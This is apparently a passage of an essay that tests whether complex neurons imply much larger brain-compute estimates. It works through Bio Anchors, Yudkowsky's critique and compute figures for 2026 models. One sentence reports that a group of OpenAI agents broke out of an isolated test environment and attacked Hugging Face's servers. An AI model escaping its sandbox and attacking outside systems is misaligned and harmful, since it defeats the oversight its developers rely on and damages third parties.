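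Dettmers's conclusion can be rejected even if his figure is accepted. Scott LeGrand, another commenter, argued that 10^21 FLOP/s was the wrong target because AI doesn't have to match a person to change the world. An octopus has about 500 million neurons and can plan and solve problems. LeGrand estimated that approximating one would take 2.5×10^19 FLOP/s and expected computers to reach that speed by 2050 at the latest, perhaps as early as 2025. He thought a program concentrating on a single task might need only a tenth as much. Dettmers largely agreed. He accepted that specialised programs could have human-like abilities in their own areas with much less computing power, and said that only a system able to learn across most fields of knowledge would need close to the compute of a brain.

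## How much would a higher brain estimate have delayed a compute-based forecast?

Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"), which Ajeya Cotra drafted for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the best-known forecast that turns a brain compute estimate into a date. If compute grows at a constant rate, replacing the forecast's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s with 10^21 delays the arrival of AI by 6 to 27 years, depending on the rate. The growth rate matters about as much as the brain estimate, and it was also the forecast's least accurate assumption.

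### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and then estimates when someone could afford that much. She uses "TAI" to mean a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her main calculation starts from the brain and has four steps:

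1. She takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The AI model therefore needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed.
2. The neural networks of 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of running compute to parameters. Dividing by about 30 gives 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Larger models need more training examples. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many.
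4. Each example has a length, the effective horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

Multiplying these together gives the training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's compute per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second, such as three or four words of text. H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant of about 1,700.

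Cotra tries the formula on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^9 parameters, and a horizon of one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 = 2×10^25 FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

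The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be scored almost immediately. But she expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution selected for over whole generations. Judging which of two models learns better might then take months or years of experience. The horizon could be shorter if developers broke long tasks into short steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

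The average task horizon can depend heavily on how training examples are divided among tasks of different lengths. Suppose a fixed share of the examples covers one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder covers ten-second tasks, and so on, with each step ten times longer, up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 4.4 years if the share is 20%, but 15 minutes if it is 80%.

Cotra therefore made short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of the calculation and added three other anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up. The genome anchor assumes a model that takes as much compute to run as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

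| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years. Cotra multiplied the brain figure by about 1,000 because AI models already needed far more data than a person. The median rose by another factor of ten when she gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would probably have built the system if so little compute were enough.

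For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10^45 for this anchor, but her report gives 10^41.

### From training compute to a date

The second half of the model projects how much compute a developer could buy and how much that compute could achieve as algorithms improve. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the model assumes that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. It also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and that better algorithms halve the compute required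 every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Together, these trends describe the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model counts transformative AI as affordable when effective compute reaches the amount an anchor requires. Combining all the anchors gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

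### Raising the brain estimate to 10^21 FLOP/s

Modeling every neuron as a seven-layer network would require roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times the brain estimate Cotra used. The higher estimate would affect some anchors more than others.

The lifetime anchor rises by the same factor of 10^6. The genome anchor does too, because the size of the genome fixes its number of parameters. The evolution anchor rises by that factor only if compute estimates for the neurons of tiny worms are too low by as much as those for human neurons.

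The three horizon anchors rise much more. In the formula, a higher brain estimate increases F by 10^6, but it also increases P by 10^6, and with it the number of training examples:

10^6 × (10^6)^0.8 = 10^6 × 10^4.8 = 10^10.8

Cotra notes the same effect, saying that a tenfold increase in running compute raises training compute by a factor of about 100. These anchors carry 65% of the weight, so the brain estimate strongly influences the whole forecast.

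However, complex neurons may not justify the larger increase. The number of examples grows because a larger model has more parameters to learn, but a neuron can learn much less than the network that imitates it, as Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out. If dendrites add computation but few learned parameters, F rises by 10^6, P hardly changes, and training compute rises by about 10^6 for the horizon anchors too. The larger figure would be right if an AI system needed a million times more learned parameters, which is a much stronger claim about the brain.

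### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the delay is:

delay in years = log(increase in training compute) / log(g)

Estimates of g differ. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The 3.6 figure may be too high, because he also gives it as the measured growth of physical compute alone, and the doubling times in Epoch AI's summary combine to give a factor of only about 2.5 a year after 2025. The table therefore uses all three rates. It also includes a brain estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, close to what the smaller copies of a cortical neuron imply.

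| Brain estimate | Increase in training compute | Delay at 2.5 times a year | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s, same amount of data | 10^2 | 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, data grows with the model | 10^3.6 | 9 years | 6 years | 3 to 4 years |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, same amount of data | 10^6 | 15 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, data grows with the model | 10^10.8 | 27 years | 19 years | 10 years |

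Each tenfold increase in required training compute delays the forecast by about two and a half years at the slowest rate and one year at the fastest. If data had to grow in proportion to parameters, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.8, the delays in the bottom row would rise to between 12 and 30 years.

These delays would matter to anyone planning around AI, but even the largest would move a median of 2052 only to about 2079. They apply only if the high estimate is correct, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the brain's computing speed, so her forecast already allowed for some of the higher estimates.

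Constant growth is an assumption, and Cotra's model didn't make it. The limits on prices and spending make a large difference here. In 2020 a dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOP. If that improves by a factor of a million and a developer spends a trillion dollars, the largest possible training run is:

10^17 FLOP per dollar × 10^6 × 10^12 dollars = 10^35 FLOP

In the model, better algorithms can reduce the requirement further, but by a factor of no more than about 10^5, and by less for most anchors. With a brain estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, the medium-horizon anchor needs at least 3×10^40 FLOP, or 2×10^45 if training data grows with model size. Neither would be affordable this century, so the higher brain estimate would probably have pushed the original model's median past 2100.

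A million-fold increase in the compute requirement causes a modest delay if compute keeps growing quickly, and an indefinite one if growth stops before reaching the new requirement. Anyone who argues that human-level AI is far off because neurons are complex is relying on growth stopping early, and needs separate evidence about how long it can last. The limits on growth in Bio Anchors are rough guesses. For instance, Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that its projections let spending on a training run rise to "$1 trillion and beyond".

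### What the forecast got wrong

According to Alexander, by 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI earlier than Bio Anchors had, with dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He asks why a model that correctly predicted the importance of compute gave a median that now looks about 20 years too late.

He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Bio Anchors. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their larger error was in how fast algorithms would improve. They expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200%, meaning that each year's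 methods needed a third as much compute as the previous year's.

Alexander traces this to Cotra's evidence. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of about ten between tasks, and is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

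An error in a growth rate compounds every year. Annual growth of 200% instead of 30% makes effective compute 2.3 times larger after one year and about 4,000 times larger after ten. After 17 years the difference exceeds a factor of a million, which is the ratio between brain compute estimates of 10^21 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

The medium-horizon anchor requires 3×10^34 FLOP, and Alexander reports that using this anchor alone barely changes the model's result. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. By a rough calculation, effective compute starting from that level would reach the anchor by 2049 if it grew 2.5 times a year, by 2041 at 3.6 times and by 2031 at 10.7 times. The last date is close to the 2030 that Crox got when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

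With a brain estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s and growth of 10.7 times a year, the same calculation gives 2037 if the amount of data stays the same, and 2042 if it grows with the model. Both dates are earlier than Cotra's original median, which she reached with a brain estimate a million times lower. They depend on today's growth continuing for another decade or more, which is far from certain because part of it comes from spending that can't multiply indefinitely.

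Cotra also understated the uncertainty in how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. She used single values for these rates, but wide distributions for brain compute and the horizon. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

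Cotra's own expectations changed before the report card appeared. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that in 2020 she gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved the median up to 2040. In Alexander's account of the model's errors, neither change came from a lower estimate of what neurons do.

Alexander also thinks the evidence has ruled out the short horizon. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that these systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they aren't transformative. This argument is weaker than the one about algorithms, because METR measures the length of the tasks a trained system can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes the experience needed to train it. Training on short examples may produce systems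 that complete long tasks, which is one of the ways she thought a short horizon might be enough.

### Yudkowsky's objection

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), rejects the whole method of forecasting AI from brain compute. In his view, brain compute doesn't determine when AI arrives, so raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s shouldn't change the forecast.

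He wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. The first is with Hans Moravec. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third. The brain shows only how much compute evolution's design uses, and evolution worked by very different methods.

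His main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expects the same of computation. For example, a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times per second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps per second, one after another, which may let it do some of the same tasks with far fewer operations.

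In the dialogue, Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that a machine would have to simulate every neurotransmitter molecule. But he grants that slower processes inside neurons, such as those that strengthen synapses, might require much more computation than people had thought. That would not change his view of AI, because he is confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that needs less computation than the brain usefully performs.

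Bio Anchors already includes better algorithms, which it assumes halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy give this reply, then tests it against the past. At that rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only starting to train networks with more than a few layers. The later data support him on this point, since progress of 200% a year would reduce the compute required by a factor of about 14 million over 15 years.

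Holden Karnofsky defends the model differently in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. In his earlier summary, he describes it as estimating when developers could afford to train a brain-sized model by fairly crude trial and error. Someone who finds a cleverer approach will need less compute and succeed sooner. Epoch AI likewise calls the brute-force route a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date.

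This is a reasonable defence of Bio Anchors, but it leaves little support for the argument from complex neurons. If the model gives a date by which crude methods should be enough to build transformative AI, a higher estimate of the brain's compute makes that date later but doesn't rule out a better method getting there sooner.

Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s but hasn't yet been right about the reason. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a fundamentally different approach, but as of early 2026, progress had come mostly from more compute and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. This is good evidence that compute matters far more to AI than the 20-watt analogy suggests, but weaker evidence for Cotra's brain comparison, because progress can follow compute closely whether the total needed is 10^28 FLOP or 10^41.

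## Have AI systems needed as much compute as the high estimates implied?

AI systems have needed far less compute than the high estimates implied. The leading models of 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems and complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and each copy probably runs on less than 10^16 FLOP/s. A brain with a seven-layer network for every neuron would use 2×10^21 FLOP/s. The compute used to train these models is also far below the lifetime figure based on that estimate.

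### Running compute

Models are easiest to check when their developers publish their size. One example is Mistral Large 4, a language model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 52 billion are active for any one token. The model contains 128 subnetworks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it uses only four of them for each token, along with one that it uses for every token.

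Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token. In tests that Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* describes, the firm Artificial Analysis measured a speed of 116 tokens per second:

52×10^9 parameters × 2 FLOP = 1.04×10^11 FLOP per token

1.04×10^11 FLOP × 116 tokens per second = 1.2×10^13 FLOP/s

That is about 1/80 of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and about 1/170,000,000 of the high estimate of 2×10^21 FLOP/s. The high estimate works out to 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, so by that measure Large 4 has the computing power of about 600 neurons, which is about twice as many as the worm that Larson studies has.

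Other open models give similar results. The table assumes that they all run at Large 4's speed and shows their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

| Model | Index score | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 116 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | 1.0×10^13 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | 9×10^12 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | 2.4×10^13 |
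| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | 4×10^12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | 4×10^12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 | 52 billion | 1.2×10^13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 49 billion | 1.1×10^13 |

GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Large 4 with about a third of the active parameters, so more compute per token doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and for very long texts it can take more than everything else. But the hardware limits how much compute the model can use. According to news.at, Mistral's examples run Large 4 on eight graphics chips. By the figures in Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, eight of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips can perform at most about 8×10^16 FLOP/s, using very low-precision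 arithmetic. Even if one user had all eight, that would be 1/25,000 of 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

### Closed models, long reasoning and many agents

The most capable models are closed, and their developers don't publish their size. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's Astra a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index, well above any model in the table. Nesov estimates that a leading model of 2026 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters, which he infers from the compute available for training and the memory of the chips that run it. This is disputed. In the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, where Nesov makes a similar argument, another commenter puts OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models at only about 100 billion. With Nesov's larger figure and Astra's measured speed of 39 tokens per second, a closed model would need:

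1.3×10^12 parameters × 2 FLOP × 39 tokens per second = 10^14 FLOP/s

Models like Astra also write long passages of reasoning before they answer. This raises the total compute for a task but not the rate, because the model still produces one token at a time. The totals are also small compared with the high estimates. Large 4 used about 2×10^19 FLOP to write the 200 million tokens it needed to complete the whole Intelligence Index. A brain running at 2×10^21 FLOP/s would perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, while one running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about five and a half hours.

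Counting input tokens changes the estimate more. On the same index, Astra generated 54 million tokens but took in 1.68 billion, about 31 times as many. Much of this input was probably text it had already processed and could partly reuse. If it had processed all the input from scratch, its average rate would have been about 3×10^15 FLOP/s. So a leading model doing difficult work may already use more compute than Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, though even this rate is about 600,000 times lower than the high estimate.

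The rate of computation rises in proportion to the number of agents (copies of a model that work through a task with software tools) running at once. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) describes a lead agent that proposes an approach and has others test alternatives at the same time. A thousand agents, each using 3×10^15 FLOP/s, would use 3×10^18 FLOP/s in total. Reaching 2×10^21 FLOP/s would take more than 600,000 agents.

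### Training compute

The lifetime anchor gives 10^24 FLOP for a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, and 2×10^30 FLOP for one that runs at 2×10^21 FLOP/s. The table compares both totals with estimates from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. The Grok 4 estimate comes instead from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10^24 FLOP | Compared with 2×10^30 FLOP |
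|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 20 times more | 100,000 times less |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 4×10^25 FLOP | 40 times more | 50,000 times less |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | 150 times more | 13,000 times less |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 500 times more | 4,000 times less |

The estimates vary in quality. Meta published enough about Llama for a fairly precise calculation, while Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers the compute from a model's test scores. For models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size make little difference when the gaps are this large.

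Epoch AI's list has no estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, and their developers haven't disclosed one. A rough figure for Astra can still be worked out from its hardware. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics chips. Infobae puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, without saying where that comes from. A Blackwell chip performs about 5×10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit arithmetic that Nesov thinks developers now use for training, and he assumes that they achieve 40% of the maximum speed:

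100,000 chips × 5×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 9×10^6 seconds = 1.8×10^27 FLOP

Nesov's estimate for a leading model of 2026 is 1.3×10^27 FLOP, but it relies on similar assumptions, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both figures are more than 1,000 times the low lifetime total and about a thousandth of the high one. Training with 2×10^30 FLOP would take the same chips more than 300 years. Infobae estimates that Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion, and at the same cost per FLOP, this training would cost about $550 billion to $1.1 trillion.

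These totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that developers use a lot of compute on experiments too, and gives a projection that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. That is 9 to 18 times the estimated cost of Astra's run. Even if all of that compute counted towards one model, it would come to roughly 3×10^28 FLOP, still only about one-sixtieth of the high lifetime figure.

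The low lifetime figure hasn't done well as a forecast either. GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute in 2023 and fell far short of the full range of human abilities. That much compute isn't enough with current methods, as Cotra expected.

The model with the most training compute also doesn't always perform best. GPT-5 used less training compute than OpenAI's previous large model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used about 6×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. If the compute estimates are right, GPT-5 matched or beat Grok 4 with less than an eighth of the training compute.

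Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, developers would pass the high figure of 2×10^30 FLOP just over four years after Astra. Nesov expects slower growth and projects about 2×10^29 FLOP for 2031, a tenth of that figure.

### What the systems can do

Astra's most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI also announced two new results about the gaps between prime numbers.

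METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and the task length drops sharply when higher reliability is required. *My picture of the present in AI* forecast that Mythos would manage tasks of only about 3.5 hours at 80% reliability.

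ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people are able to solve. OpenAI reports a score of 99% for GPT-6 Astra, but the result depends heavily on the test setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the fairer comparison with other developers' models. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. OpenAI describes similar features in its coding tool Codex, where Astra can keep notes and search earlier messages instead of relying on a compressed summary. Both tests used the same model, so much of its shortfall in the first came from poorer handling of its own records, which has little to do with the complexity of its units.

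All of these tasks are done on a computer. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's launch message as "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you", which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most other physical work. Astra's results on computer tasks are also uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on one test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 42.4% on another.

These systems also can't reliably do research unsupervised. OpenAI presents Astra as an assistant that examines data in specialist software and helps researchers weigh evidence and choose their next step. Leaving such systems unsupervised is also risky. According to PC Gamer, a few weeks before Astra's launch, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman said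 more cautiously that people define the term differently and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would probably meet most people's definition.

### Testing the third premise

Premise 3 of the argument from complex neurons is that an AI system must match the brain's compute to match the brain. If the brain uses 2×10^21 FLOP/s, premise 3 is false for the research mathematics problems that Astra solves, because Astra uses less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute. If the brain uses only 10^15 FLOP/s, premise 3 could be true, but premise 2 would be false, because complex neurons wouldn't raise the brain's compute much above what synapse counts suggest. Either way, complex neurons are no reason to think that AI systems need more compute for tasks they already do.

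The results don't show which of these is correct. If a system succeeds at a task with 10^14 FLOP/s, that much compute is enough for the task, given the system's training. This doesn't measure how much compute a brain uses, so Astra's scores aren't evidence that dendrites are simple.

A defender of the high estimate would have to argue that mathematicians use only a tiny fraction of their brains for mathematics, far less than the thirtieth of his brainpower that Moravec suggested Kasparov could apply to chess. At 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^14 FLOP/s is the computing power of 5,000 neurons, and 3×10^15 FLOP/s is that of 150,000. A mathematician surely uses far more of her 86 billion neurons than that. If those neurons do as much computing as the high estimate says, the brain does mathematics extremely inefficiently, and a machine can do the same work with less computation.

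A model's failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack compute, suitable training data, a body, or software that lets it keep track of a long task. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are an example, since the model's failures in the standard set-up could easily have been mistaken for a limit of its size.

### Abilities that are still missing

The most obvious reply is that these systems lack some human abilities, and the missing ones may be the ones that need the brain's full compute. The comparison doesn't rule this out. Premise 3 could be false for mathematics but true for another ability, and a forecast of AI that matches people at everything depends on the hardest ability. Christiano's view that the brain is close to maximally efficient at some tasks partly supports this reply.

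The evidence doesn't suggest that seeing or moving needs 10^21 FLOP/s, although both are natural candidates because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them. Large 4 handles images with a component of only 1.6 billion parameters, though it surely misses things that a person would notice. A honeybee flies, navigates and lands on flowers with about a million neurons. Even if simulating each neuron took a seven-layer network, simulating the whole brain would need about 2×10^16 FLOP/s, which eight Blackwell chips can reach at maximum speed. Human hands do harder things than a bee's legs, and no robot yet shows how much compute those things need.

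Complex neurons might help explain why people learn from much less data than AI models do, but that is a separate question from how much compute a trained system needs.

This reply has also become weaker as AI has improved. In 2015 a sceptic could say that high estimates of brain compute explained why no machine had general abilities in language, programming or mathematics. A sceptic now has to apply the argument to fewer abilities, and explain why those need millions of times more compute than the others.

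### Learning from what people wrote

Another reply is that AI models get much of their ability from work that human brains have already done. A proof in a textbook may have taken its author years and many failed attempts. A model that trains on the proof learns the successful method without repeating the search. Its training compute therefore leaves out a large part of the computation behind its abilities, so comparing training compute with a lifetime of brain activity understates how much computation machine learning depends on.

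The missing part could be huge. In his comment, Nesov suggests that a leading model has about 1.2 trillion active parameters and trains on 120 tokens for each, which makes 1.4×10^14 tokens. If a person wrote every token and spent one second on it, the text would represent more than four million years of thought. The brain compute behind it would be:

1.4×10^14 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.4×10^29 FLOP

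1.4×10^14 seconds × 2×10^21 FLOP/s = 3×10^35 FLOP

Even the lower total is about 100 times the compute used to train such a model. Both totals are very rough. They may be too high, because training data includes copies, images and computer-generated text, and little of what goes on in a writer's brain affects the words. But most thinking is never written down, so one second per token may be too short for a theorem. Even so, the calculation shows that the reply should be taken seriously.

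It doesn't affect the comparison of running compute, however. Once training is over, the model has only its parameters and the computer it runs on. If it then solves a new problem while running at 10^14 FLOP/s, that rate was enough to solve the problem, wherever the model's knowledge came from.

For training, the reply changes what the figures mean more than it changes a forecast. The text already exists, so developers don't have to repeat the thinking that produced it. People also inherit what earlier people worked out. A student learns in a few months what took mathematicians centuries to develop, and the lifetime anchor counts only the computation in the student's own brain. Models differ from people mainly in how much they inherit, since they take in far more text than anyone could read.

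The reply matters most where there is little to copy. Few people write down how they balance a tray or judge that a patient looks unwell, and future discoveries aren't written down anywhere. AI systems would have to learn these things by trial and error, which could take much more compute than learning from text. They can do this where a computer can check the result quickly. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without studying human games. Astra's part in solving open problems is also some evidence that models can go beyond their sources, since nobody had written down the answers, although people had developed many of the methods. It isn't clear how far this extends to fields where checking an answer takes months or requires an experiment.

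### What evolution contributed

Before a person learns anything, evolution has already shaped the brain's layout, its learning rules and many of its instincts. The lifetime anchor leaves out this search, which Cotra's evolution anchor puts at 10^41 FLOP. On this view, the lifetime figure is the wrong standard, and AI models seem to need little compute only because the comparison omits the part of making a brain that took the most.

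This is a fair criticism of the lifetime anchor, but it doesn't support premise 3. The compute evolution used to find the brain's design isn't part of the FLOP/s a brain uses while it works. The complexity of human neurons also adds little to the estimate of evolution's compute, since most of Cotra's total comes from creatures about as simple as worms.

AI developers have so far avoided repeating evolution's search. If Astra took about 2×10^27 FLOP to train, the evolution anchor is about 50 trillion times larger. Researchers design networks and training methods, test them on small models and keep what works, which is a far more direct search than random mutation. Evolution produced the researchers' brains, so in that sense AI development also benefits from its work. But developers get that benefit by paying researchers, and a compute requirement can delay them only if they have to buy the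 compute.

It is still uncertain whether evolution produced something that current training methods can't reproduce with modest compute. One candidate is the ability to learn a new skill from very little experience, which Cotra thought might require training on tasks with horizons of months or years. If developers could produce this ability only through a search like evolution's, they would need far more compute than anyone can afford, even if every neuron turned out to be simple.

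## Does neuron complexity explain why people learn from less data than AI?

People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Researchers call this a gap in sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Complex neurons might help explain the gap even if AI systems can perform well without them. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, raised this possibility in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said human neurons might do more computing than people think, and that AI might be harder to improve if this is important for learning.

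There is little evidence so far that dendrites reduce how much data a learner needs. Experiments with artificial dendrites have mostly shown that they let networks use fewer parameters, and several other explanations of why people learn from less data than AI fit the evidence at least as well.

### How large the gap is

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 26 to 91 million by age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 50 million by age five. It cites several studies suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by that age.

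Meta reported training Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^13 words. That is 100,000 times the 10^8 words a child might hear by age 13. With Nesov's estimate of 1.4×10^14 tokens for a leading model of 2026, the ratio is about a million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, which fits the language models of the early 2020s.

These ratios exaggerate the gap, because the model learns far more than the child does. Llama also learned programming, several languages and a good deal of law and chemistry from its training text. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see whether it learns what a child learns.

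### Models trained on a child's share of words

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares the larger limit to the number of words a person might encounter in their first 13 years.

Bazin and colleagues compare results on BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

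| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

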